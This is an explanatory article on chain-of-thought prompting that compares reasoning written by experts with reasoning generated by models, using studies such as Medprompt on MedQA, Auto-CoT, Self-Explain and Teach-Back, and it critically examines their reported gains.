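# Expert-written and model-generated chain-of-thought prompts: when each helps language models

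## Chain-of-thought prompts and who writes the reasoning

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting means wording a request so that the model writes these steps. People use it for questions that take several steps to answer, such as a multi-part sum or a legal claim with several conditions. Either a person trained in the field or a language model can write the steps that the prompted model has to follow. Researchers have compared human-written and model-written reasoning since 2022, and each has done better in some comparisons.

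A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The prompt is the text that a person supplies at the start. Changing the prompt does not change the program.

This loop is why writing steps can affect the answer. A model that answers immediately can use only the computation behind its first few tokens. If it writes steps first, it computes the answer from the question and those steps, so a harder problem can get more computation. Mistakes also carry forward, because a wrong step becomes part of the text from which the model continues.

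### One question, four prompts

In an example from contract law, a seller posts a letter on Monday offering a painting for $5,000. On Tuesday she posts a second letter withdrawing the offer. On Wednesday the buyer, who has seen only the first letter, posts an acceptance. The second letter arrives on Thursday. Is there a contract? Under the traditional common-law rules there is, because an acceptance by post takes effect when the buyer posts it, on Wednesday, and a withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the buyer, on Thursday.

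A plain prompt contains only the task and this question. A model that answers straight away could easily write "no", because the seller withdrew on Tuesday and the buyer accepted on Wednesday.

A request for steps adds a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The model can then write out intermediate steps, but it must recall both rules and apply them in a sensible order without help.

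An expert-written worked example puts a solved question in front of the new one, for the model to imitate. A contract lawyer might write this:

> A dealer posts an offer to sell a boat. The buyer posts an acceptance on 3 May, but the letter never arrives. Is there a contract? An acceptance by post takes effect when the buyer posts it, even if it goes missing. The buyer posted it while the offer was still open, so there is a contract. The answer is yes.

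The example shows a way of arguing and contains one of the two rules needed to answer the painting question. The model still has to supply the other, the rule on withdrawals.

An expert-written reasoning outline solves no case at all. It lists what to do with any dispute of this kind:

1. Check that the offer reached the buyer.
2. Find the day on which any withdrawal reached the buyer. The day of posting does not count.
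3. Find the day on which the buyer posted the acceptance.
4. If the buyer posted the acceptance before the withdrawal arrived, there is a contract.

This outline contains all the law needed to answer the question. If it raises a model's score, the model may not have known what order to take the steps in, or it may not have known or recalled a rule. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

In the last three cases, the model still writes its own chain of thought about the painting. "Expert-written" describes only the text in the prompt. Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it has no worked examples and few-shot if it has a handful, so only the worked example among these four cases makes a few-shot prompt.

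### Origins in 2022

Few-shot prompts originally showed a model some questions with only their final answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the reasoning between each question and its answer. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution calculates that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11. With these examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 56.9% of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only answers. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense,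 and often scored lower than they did with answer-only examples. That threshold has since fallen, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, partly because developers now train models to write chains of thought.

Machine-learning researchers wrote the eight examples, which cover school arithmetic. Any careful adult has enough expertise for that, but not for medicine or law. Wei and colleagues checked whether the writer made a difference. A co-author they call Annotator A wrote the first set of steps and also a terser version. Two more co-authors, B and C, independently wrote steps for the same questions, with no instructions on style. The researchers also drew three other sets of eight solved problems from the GSM8K training data, where crowd workers had written the solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another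 Google model. MAWPS is another collection of word problems, the sports task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and the coin task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone.

| Who wrote the steps in the examples | GSM8K | MAWPS | Sports | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (bare answers) | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Annotator A | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 99.6 |
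| Annotator A, terse version | 11.1 | 59.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Annotator B | 15.5 | 58.2 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| Annotator C | 17.6 | 60.1 | 81.1 | 71.4 |
| Crowd workers, three sets | 12.6–12.7 | 53.9–60.9 | not tested | not tested |

Every version beat bare answers, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the method does not depend on a particular linguistic style. That is fair, but the writer still affected the scores. On GSM8K, the best and worst sets of steps differed by 6.5 points, almost as much as the 7.8 points gained from A's original steps. On the coin task, A and C differed by 28 points, though C's score also varied a good deal with the order of the examples. The difference was starker in preliminary experiments on reversing a list of five items, where two co-authors tried hard and could not write steps that worked, but a third wrote steps that let the model solve the task perfectly.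 Wei and colleagues suggested that a language model might write the steps instead, with the best ones chosen by testing them on held-out questions.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples from the prompt. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its steps. The second prompt adds an ending such as "Therefore, the answer is" to all of that text, and the model completes it. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the MultiArith word problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Reynolds and McDonell had proposed a similar prompt in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but had not measured it against other prompts. When Kojima and colleagues tested it on MultiArith, it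 reached 72.2%, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, about the same as no added sentence. Asking for steps made little difference on the two easiest sets of arithmetic problems, which do not need several steps, and the researchers reported no gain on commonsense questions either.

Kojima and colleagues also tested the eight hand-written examples on the same model, which then scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. In this first comparison, the human-written examples beat steps that the model produced unaided by 14 and 8 points. But the examples had to fit the task. With examples about commonsense questions, accuracy on MultiArith was 27.0%, far below what the single sentence achieved. Someone therefore has to write a new prompt for each new kind of problem, which *Agentic Large Language Models* identifies as the original method's main drawback.

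### Author, form and timing

An expert-written prompt and a model-generated one can differ in three respects, and many studies change more than one at a time.

Chain-of-thought prompts differ in who writes the reasoning and what form it takes. The steps may come from an expert, from the model that will answer the question, or from a different and often stronger model. Sometimes a model drafts the steps and people correct them. The reasoning can be written as a worked example, an outline or a longer procedure. Procedures include skill files, which are written instructions (sometimes with scripts and reference material) that an AI agent can consult during a task.

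Chain-of-thought prompts also differ in when the reasoning is written. Somebody can write it in advance and reuse it for every question, or the model can write new reasoning for each question as it works. Timing is easy to overlook because it usually depends on who the author is. An expert can't practically write separate reasoning for each of a thousand exam questions, so expert text is nearly always general and written beforehand. A model can plan for each specific question. If its plan works better than the expert's outline, the reason may be that specific steps help more than general ones, whoever writes them. Writing in advance also has an advantage, because people can check the text before anyone relies on it. For example, they can have a model solve questions with known answers and keep only the solutions that reach the right answer.

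Kojima and colleagues compared worked examples that people had written in advance with steps that the model wrote during the task. Author, form and timing all differed, so the 14-point difference on MultiArith cannot be credited to human authorship alone. Medprompt, a prompting method for medical exam questions, allows a cleaner comparison because both clinicians and the model wrote worked examples. The study of insider trading cases compares an expert's outline with the model's own plan. This comparison is closer to the choice that a practitioner faces but harder to interpret.

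### Why a comparison needs a plain prompt

Comparing a model's own worked examples with human-written ones shows which work better, but not whether either improves on a prompt without examples. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics, on GSM8K. It scored 85.5% with examples it had written itself, at most 74.2% with human-written ones, and 83.8% with a plain zero-shot prompt. Most of the difference between the two kinds of examples therefore came from the human-written ones lowering the score. Kojima and colleagues pointed out that Wei and colleagues' original experiments also lacked a zero-shot result, since they compared worked examples only with examples that gave just the answer.

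However, models can write out reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. When the prompt contained no instruction about working, nearly all the GSM8K answers from 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) ran past 16 tokens. When the prompt forbade any working, a third still ran past that length. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. In the main run, a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) found an actual step toward the solution in 63% of the long GSM8K answers. The rest mostly added filler, such as a restatement of the question.

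The measured gain from asking a model to reason in steps depends on whether the comparison prompt stops it from reasoning anyway. Ariel and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on competition mathematics with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Asking for steps improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for the final answer alone, but the model had answered at length 79% of the time when asked for the answer alone. When the researchers began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, the gain from asking for steps was 16.0 points. This larger gain measures how much written reasoning helps the model. The gain over a plain prompt measures how much the added text helps beyond the reasoning the model would have written anyway, so it is the more relevant figure when deciding whether to pay an expert to write that text. Only four of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel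 and colleagues examined had constrained the direct answer.

Reasoning models take this habit further because their developers train them to produce a long chain of thought before every hard answer, whatever the prompt. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained an early one, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers in the right format and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to imitate, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Its steps were hard to read and mixed languages, so for the full model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first collected thousands of examples of a more conversational, human-like thinking process. Today OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from users, lets them set how much effort the model spends, and rejects requests to turn reasoning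 off in GPT-6.2 Astra. Thinking is also always on in the newest Claude models. In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic recommends a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" over a hand-written plan, saying it often produces better reasoning, but adds that worked examples still shape how the model thinks. Anthropic offers this as a rule of thumb and gives no figures.

### Two questions

Comparing expert-written and model-generated reasoning can show which gives better results, for which models, in which fields, and in what form. It can also help explain why the written steps help. If an expert's steps help because of what they contain, the content of a chain of thought should affect the model's answer. If very different steps help equally, they may help for another reason, such as showing the model what format to use or allowing it more computation before it answers.

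Wei and colleagues tested which features of a chain of thought help LaMDA. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, which added tokens but no content, it solved 6.4% of GSM8K, about the same as with bare answers (6.5%). It solved 6.1% when it wrote its reasoning after the answer, and 14.3% when it wrote its reasoning first. The researchers also read 50 chains of thought that led to correct answers and found nearly all of them sound, but warned that this was probably because a free-form number is hard to guess. A model can much more easily reach the right answer through wrong steps on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and medical licensing and bar exams rely heavily on multiple choice.

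## Worked examples written by clinicians and by the model

Medicine is a good field for testing Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a language model write the steps for its own prompts. Examiners have already supplied the answers to thousands of questions, and Google had prepared a set of worked examples with clinicians that could serve as a baseline. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write its own worked examples and compared them with Google's on MedQA, a collection of four-option questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination.

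### How Medprompt works

Their method, Medprompt, starts with a preparation stage that runs once, on training questions kept apart from the test:

1. A small separate model turns each training question into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for questions with similar meanings.
2. GPT-4 reads the question and its options, writes a chain of thought and picks an answer.
3. A program compares that answer with the answer key. If they match, it stores the question, embedding, reasoning and answer. If they don't, it discards the question.

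The remaining steps run for every test question:

4. The program computes the test question's embedding and finds the five stored questions closest to it, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers.
5. It places those five, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers, in front of the test question.
6. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins. The shuffling is there because GPT-4 tends to favour some option positions whatever they contain.

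Step 3 checks only the final letter, so a chain of thought that amounts to a blind guess among four options will pass a quarter of the time. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that bad reasoning can get through, and one of their own examples seems to have a wrong explanation that would pass because the answer is right. A marathon runner has rib pain and two ribs that do not move properly as he breathes, and GPT-4 has to choose the muscle that would help correct this. It correctly picks the pectoralis minor, a chest muscle, but explains that the muscle can pull the ribs down during exhalation when the shoulder blade is fixed. The muscle actually lifts the ribs, which is why it helps when they are stuck in the exhaled position.

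Nori and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether GPT-4 was given the correct answer when it wrote its reasoning. In their algorithm, the model predicts the answer, but elsewhere they describe giving it pairs of questions and correct answers. A model given the correct answer can work backwards from it, and then step 3 would catch very little. The prompt template they print has no slot for the correct answer, so the algorithm's version is more likely.

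### Doing without an answer key

An earlier method, Auto-CoT, introduced in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), uses only the test questions and has no answers to check against. A program sorts the questions into clusters of similar ones, usually eight. In each cluster it starts with the question nearest the centre, and the model answers it after the sentence "Let's think step by step". The program keeps the result if the question has at most 60 tokens and the reasoning has at most five steps. Otherwise it tries the next question. Long questions and long chains of thought contained more mistakes, so the length limits serve as a crude substitute for an answer key. The program then puts the chosen examples in front of every test question.

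Zhang and colleagues used clusters because their first approach had failed. They had given GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) the examples most similar to each test question, as Medprompt later did, and tested it on 128 MultiArith problems that it had got wrong when simply asked for steps. With similar examples in the prompt, it still failed 46.9% of them, compared with 25.8% with random examples. In one problem, a chef has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, each potato takes 9 minutes, and the model must work out how long the rest will take. The most similar examples were also about chefs and potatoes, and in each the model had calculated the time for all the potatoes instead of only those left. It made the same mistake on the test question. With random examples, about photo albums and restaurant bills, it correctly answered 63 minutes.

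Similar examples did help when the reasoning came from annotated training data. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, they gave 39.7% accuracy, against 35.8% for the standard hand-written examples. So similarity is useful when the examples are right, but it spreads errors when they are wrong. Medprompt can pick the nearest questions because step 3 has already removed the chains that end in a wrong answer. Auto-CoT has no such filter, so it chooses varied examples instead. With varied examples, accuracy on MultiArith did not drop much even when half of them were wrong.

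Zhang and colleagues report that Auto-CoT equalled or beat hand-written examples on all ten of their tests, with a margin of a point or less on eight. They took the hand-written scores from Wei and colleagues, but Kojima and colleagues' scores for the same examples and model were slightly above Auto-CoT's 92.0% on MultiArith and 47.9% on GSM8K. The comparison is best read as a tie between Auto-CoT and hand-written examples that took no special expertise to write.

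### What the clinicians wrote

Google's examples come from its work on Med-PaLM, a medical language model. According to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), the researchers worked with a panel of qualified clinicians to choose the examples and write the reasoning. Nori and colleagues used the version made for the next model, Med-PaLM 2. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) print that version in full in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* and say only that "we" crafted it, though Nori and colleagues attribute it to clinical experts.

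The prompt gives a general instruction to work step by step, followed by five solved questions. Each solution has a stock opening phrase and then one to three sentences of reasoning. Two of the five questions concern osteopathic manipulation, a fairly narrow part of medicine.

The fourth describes a woman whose husband died eight months ago. She is sad, eats little and sleeps badly. She has also begun to check her door lock five times before going out, and to count exactly five pieces of toilet paper before using them. Which neurotransmitter should drug treatment target? The answer is serotonin, because the rituals point to obsessive-compulsive disorder, which doctors usually treat with drugs that act on serotonin. The prompt never mentions the disorder or the rituals in its reasoning, so a model that imitated it would learn to skip the diagnosis. The reasoning is instead that she is sad,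 that only dopamine and serotonin among the options could lift her mood, and that serotonin may also help with her appetite and sleep.

### The direct test

Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 with each prompt, using five fixed examples and no voting. It answered 83.8% of the MedQA questions correctly with the expert-written reasoning and 86.9% with its own. Using its own reasoning, it got about 39 more of the 1,273 questions right, which reduced its errors by about a fifth.

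The 3.1-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. It is 1.03 points for the clinicians' prompt and 0.95 for GPT-4's. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 1.4 points. Two equally good prompts would then differ by up to about 2.7 points in 95% of such tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the true advantage would be 0.4 to 5.8 points.

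This is a cautious estimate, because both prompts were tested on the same questions. Only questions that the model answers correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with the other can create a gap in scores. If there were 150 of these, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 24 questions, or 1.9 points. The two totals alone aren't enough to calculate the real number. Still, GPT-4's prompt was probably better than the clinicians' prompt for questions like these.

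The test had only one set of examples from each source, so it does not establish whether GPT-4 writes better examples than clinicians do. On GSM8K, scores from Wei and colleagues' sets of human-written steps differed by up to twice the gap between GPT-4's examples and the clinicians'. Wei and colleagues used a much weaker model, but a second panel of clinicians, or five other chains of thought from GPT-4, could well have changed the result.

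Nori and colleagues note that GPT-4's reasoning was also longer than the clinicians' and went in finer steps. In the marathon runner example, the expert-written reasoning after the stock opening is a single 18-word sentence, which points out that only the pectoralis minor attaches to the right ribs. GPT-4's reasoning has about 70 words. Nobody asked the clinicians to write more or shortened GPT-4's reasoning to match theirs, so the extra detail could account for the whole gap.

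The two prompts may not have used the same five questions, either. The marathon runner question appears with both explanations, which suggests they did, but Nori and colleagues never say so. If GPT-4's examples covered other topics, the choice of questions could explain some of the gap. Google had also written its prompt for its own models, not GPT-4.

The filter relies on answers that people supplied, so Nori and colleagues' claim that automated reasoning removes the dependence on special human expertise is true only of the reasoning. An answer key takes much less work to produce than a set of written explanations, and for exams it already exists. For a clinic's unsolved cases, or a legal question that no court has settled, someone would first have to supply the answers.

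Nori and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, but tested neither. The first is that GPT-4's reasoning may suit its own strengths and limitations. Self-Explain, a separate method in which a model writes its own explanations of solved questions, is based on the same idea. The second is that the experts' text may contain assumptions that do not hold across all of MedQA, while GPT-4's is more neutral. This would fit the two osteopathic questions, but only if GPT-4's prompt used different questions. A simpler possibility is that the clinicians' reasoning lacked detail.

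### The 3.1 points and the 90.2%

Medprompt became known for the full system's score of 90.2% on MedQA, the first result above 90%. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medical questions, had reached 86.5%. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives the score at each stage of building the system. The table shows these scores along with those of the two prompts from the direct test.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | MedQA, % correct |
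|---|---|
| No examples | 81.7 |
| Random examples, answers only | 83.9 |
| Five fixed examples, expert-written reasoning | 83.8 |
| Five fixed examples, GPT-4's reasoning | 86.9 |
| Random examples, GPT-4's reasoning | 87.3 |
| Most similar examples, GPT-4's reasoning | 88.4 |
| The same, with a vote over shuffled options (full Medprompt) | 90.2 |

The full system scores 6.4 points higher than the clinicians' prompt, and the difference found in the direct test is about half of that. Much of the rest comes from choosing similar examples and from voting. Voting would work just as well with expert-written examples. Choosing similar examples would too if clinicians could write explanations for thousands of questions, but that is more practical for a model. Nori and colleagues warn that the gain credited to each part depends on the order in which they added the parts.

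In the same table, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with examples that included the clinicians' reasoning and 83.9% with random examples that included no reasoning. The example questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that the clinicians' explanations helped GPT-4 more than bare answers did. Adding GPT-4's own explanations to random examples raised the score by 3.4 points. The result of the direct test may therefore owe more to the clinicians' five brief explanations being unhelpful than to the model outdoing good expert reasoning.

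Nori and colleagues also ran Medprompt on eight other exam sets, including law, accounting and nursing, where it scored an average of 7.3 points higher than a prompt with no examples. They did not test expert-written reasoning on these exams.

### Examples that the model invents

Medprompt and Auto-CoT both start from real questions. Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, had the model write the questions too. Their method takes two calls for each test question. In the first, the model reads the test question and writes several similar ones with step-by-step solutions. In the second, it answers the test question with those examples in the prompt. The method uses no training set or answer key. A program checks the format of the examples but not whether they are correct.

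They compared this with ready-made examples from earlier papers and from the test collections, using the same number of each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the examples include reasoning. MATH has competition math problems, ARC has school science questions, MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and C-Eval has Chinese exam questions. Llama 2 is an open-weight model from Meta, used here in its 34-billion-parameter version.

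| Test | GPT-3.5, ready-made | GPT-3.5, own | GPT-4, ready-made | GPT-4, own | Llama 2, ready-made | Llama 2, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.2 | 33.5 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 77.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| ARC | 87.9 | 86.9 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 68.7 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 69.6 | 71.4 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| C-Eval | 53.1 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 67.8 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

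The model's own examples beat the ready-made ones in 11 of the 15 comparisons, by at most 2.3 points, and never trailed by more than 1.2. They also beat a request for steps without examples in all 15, by between 1.8 and 11.1 points, so the small gap between the two sets of examples doesn't mean that both were useless. Li and colleagues describe the ready-made examples as hand-crafted, but GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in the ARC ones, so the ARC row compares two kinds of model-written text.

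On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Li and colleagues used examples without reasoning. The difference was again small. GPT-3.5 scored 75.6% with invented examples and 73.8% with ready-made ones, while GPT-4 scored 83.0% and 83.5%, respectively.

Two prompts can produce similar overall scores but correct answers to different questions. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 77.0% with examples it had generated and 77.4% with ready-made ones, yet on about 22% of the questions it answered correctly with only one of the two prompts. On MMLU, it did clearly better with its own examples in physics and chemistry and worse in history and politics.

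Li and colleagues attribute the good results partly to how well the examples fit each question, since the model writes new examples each time while the ready-made ones stay the same for every question. The two sets of examples therefore differ in when they were written as well as in who wrote them.

The invented examples were often wrong. One GSM8K question concerns Halley's comet, which returns every 75 years. Bill's father saw it at 30, and Bill saw it for the second time at three times that age, so he was 15 the first time. GPT-3.5 generated five variants and got three wrong, including one in which Lisa first sees the comet at age 205. It set up the equations correctly but made mistakes solving them, and it still gave the right answer for Bill. Li and colleagues found that when bad examples preceded a right answer, the errors were mostly in arithmetic, in badly posed questions or in the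 way their program extracted the answer, and seldom in the logic.

Correct examples were associated with correct answers. Li and colleagues read the examples for 20 GSM8K questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly and 20 that it got wrong. All five examples were correct for 13 of the questions it answered correctly, but for only 2 of those it got wrong. This doesn't prove that incorrect examples caused the wrong answers, because a model that can't solve a problem will probably also fail on the variants it invents.

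In programming, by contrast, the invented examples were mostly correct but too easy. The same simple exercise was among the first two examples for 17 of the 32 problems that Li and colleagues inspected. Some of GPT-3.5's answers also became too simple.

### Which models can do this

A model must be fairly capable to write useful examples for itself. Two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, often could not produce five examples in the required format, so Li and colleagues asked them for only one. On GSM8K, these weaker models did better with the ready-made examples than with their own.

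Worked examples of any kind can lower the accuracy of small models. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, applied the parts of Medprompt to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The model scored highest on MedQA, at 64.03%, when asked to reason step by step without examples, and adding examples consistently lowered its accuracy.

Even the stronger models in these experiments, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Microsoft researchers have since revisited Medprompt with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*.

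## Why a model may learn better from its own explanations

Nori and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's explanations might suit its own strengths, but did not test the idea. Zhao, Yao and colleagues proposed a theory of why this might happen, and a method based on it, in *SELF-EXPLAIN* (2023), and extended both in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2024). Their theory is that worked examples help a model most when they resemble the text it was trained on. A model's own explanations should resemble that text, because the model draws on its training to write them. A clinician's explanation may be equally correct but use wording that is uncommon in that text.

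### An idea from memory research

The hypothesis comes from the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson, who described "encoding specificity" in 1973. On their account, a cue brings back a memory only if the person stored the two together. In their experiments, people learned a list of words, each paired with a loosely related one, such as "chair" with "glue". Later the researchers asked for words that go with "table". People often came up with "chair" without recognising it from the list, but they could recall it when they saw "glue".

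Zhao and colleagues treat a language model as a memory of this kind, in which training stores information and the prompt acts as the cue. Suppose that during training a model read a passage C, then a question x and its answer y. If a prompt later places C before x, the model should be very likely to produce y. Real prompts rarely repeat training text exactly, so the claim is that y becomes more likely the more closely the prompt resembles what the model read. This is hard to check because OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training data, so Zhao and colleagues use what a model writes about a question as a stand-in for what it read.

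### The Self-Explain procedure

Let x be a question, y its answer, π an explanation and θ the model's parameters. With a set of worked examples, e, in the prompt, the model answers a new question x with

ŷ = argmax_y P(y | e, x, θ)

where "argmax_y" means the y that makes the expression after it largest. Zhao and colleagues define the best explanation for an example as the one that makes its answer most likely:

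π* = argmax_π P(y | x, π, θ)

Nobody can search all possible texts for π*. Self-Explain instead asks for the explanation that the model itself finds most likely, given the question, the answer and an instruction γ:

π_self = argmax_π P(π | x, y, γ, θ)

The model receives a solved question and an instruction to explain how to reach the answer, and its explanation becomes the reasoning in a worked example. Five such examples go in front of every test question. In the full method, the model writes up to five explanations of each example, using different lines of reasoning, and a program picks one at random. This is meant to stop the model from copying a line of reasoning that fits only one case.

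Zhao and colleagues argue that a model's own explanation (π_self) comes close to the optimal one (π*). OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave the example's answer an average probability of 99.96% after a self-explanation, compared with 89.05% after a human explanation. But an explanation written to justify a known answer will usually reveal that answer, so these figures don't show that self-explanations help the model with other questions.

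### Results with GPT-3.5

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on MedQA, on MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams) and on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need an unstated step, such as whether ramen would be bad for someone with heart failure. The human reasoning for MedQA came from Google's Med-PaLM set, and the other two datasets included their own.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Zhao and colleagues do not state how many questions they used, so the sizes are those of the standard test sets. For MedMCQA, the size is that of the validation set because the test answers are not public. The last column gives the score difference that two equally good prompts would exceed in only 5% of tests if their scores were independent.

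| Test | Questions | Human reasoning | Own, one explanation each | Own, several varied | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 3.8 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 2.1 |
| StrategyQA | 490 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 6.2 |

With one explanation per example, none of the gaps exceeds the limit, and there is practically no gap on MedMCQA. With several varied explanations, GPT-3.5's advantage exceeds the limit on both medical tests, but only barely on MedQA. It falls short on StrategyQA, unless Zhao and colleagues used the 2,290 questions with public answers, which would lower the limit to 2.9 points. Both prompts were tested on the same questions, so the true limits are probably somewhat lower.

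The human writers supplied only one explanation per question, so the single-explanation column is the fairer comparison of human-written and model-written explanations, and its results are inconclusive. Variety among the model's explanations accounts for about half of their advantage on MedQA and nearly all of it on MedMCQA. Nobody tested several varied human explanations per question.

The larger gains also depend on how the instruction γ is worded. Zhao and colleagues tried four wordings, and the table reports the best. On MedMCQA, the other three scored 54.2% to 54.6%, at most 1.5 points above the score with human reasoning. The MedQA scores also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2023 version they were 61.7% with human reasoning and 63.7% with varied self-explanations. Both scores fell in the revision, but the gap between them doubled.

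Some of the human reasoning was poor. For a MedMCQA question about which kind of oxygen shortage shock causes, the entire human explanation is the correct letter and a textbook reference. GPT-3.5 explains that shock lowers blood pressure, so less blood reaches the tissues. A model could learn more from GPT-3.5's explanation because it gives a reason for the answer, whether or not the model wrote it.

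On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 scored 46.8% with examples that gave only answers, and 45.6% when asked for steps without any examples. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model may often have failed to give a definite yes or no. Worked examples with reasoning may help partly by correcting this, whether a person or a model wrote them.

### When another model writes the explanations

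In the 2024 version, Zhao and colleagues also had models write explanations for one another. They call the model that writes the explanations the teacher and the model that answers the student. The models included GPT-3.5 and two open-weight 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. A stronger teacher was not always better for the student. A student's accuracy tended to be higher when the teacher's explanations were more similar to its own.

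The similarity scores come from ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, so they can't separate wording from content. In the case of the widow who keeps checking her door lock, Llama 2 and Mistral both name obsessive-compulsive disorder in their explanations, but Google's expert-written reasoning does not. The two models' explanations overlap partly because both contain the diagnosis. An explanation could therefore resemble the student's own, and also work well, simply because it includes the right medical facts.

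Zhao and colleagues then tried to make a teacher model more like its student, with a method they call Teach-Back. The student explains a set of solved questions, the researchers train the teacher on these explanations for five passes, and the teacher then writes the examples for the student's prompt. With Mistral as the trained teacher and GPT-3.5 as the student, these examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on medical questions about 5 points above its score with human-written reasoning.

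Teach-Back is a roundabout method in practice, since anyone who has GPT-3.5's explanations could put them straight into the prompt. It is more interesting as an experiment, because the same model is the teacher before and after training. But the training can improve the content of an explanation as well as make its style more familiar. Llama 2's original explanation of the widow's case discusses only serotonin. After training on Mistral's explanations, Llama 2 also rules out dopamine, glutamate and norepinephrine, as Mistral had done.

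### Explanations of wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a wrong answer to each example question and asked it to explain how to reach that answer. With these misleading explanations in the prompt, it scored 59.4% on MedQA, compared with 59.6% when it had explained the right answers, a difference of about three questions. On MedMCQA the scores were 56.0% and 56.6%, and on StrategyQA 59.1% and 59.7%. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the kind of text matters, not its correctness. If they are right, Self-Explain would not need an answer key.

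The result suggests that a model learns how to answer from a few medical examples more than it learns facts. Explanations about five unrelated patients contain almost nothing that the model needs for a sixth, so errors in them are unlikely to do harm. The model can copy how much to write, what to consider and when to choose an option. It would do this whether or not the examples resembled its training data, so the result does not favour the training-match hypothesis over the alternatives.

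Two of the MedQA self-explanations that Zhao and colleagues print are about the wrong patient. The one for a marathon runner with rib pain recommends an antibiotic for a pregnant woman, and the one for a man with a sore throat describes a vomiting infant. This may be a mistake in the appendix. But if the prompts contained the same texts, the content of the examples mattered even less than Zhao and colleagues thought.

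Later experiments show that mismatched reasoning does more harm in some conditions than others. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models up to 128 solved geometry problems, then replaced every solution with a copy of the first one. With 16 examples, the swap made no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, and the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better. With 128 examples, the smaller model answered 6 fewer of the 479 questions correctly, and the larger one 12 fewer. Chung and colleagues conclude that the models use the procedures in the examples, but the models kept nearly all of their accuracy, so they use those procedures a little at most.

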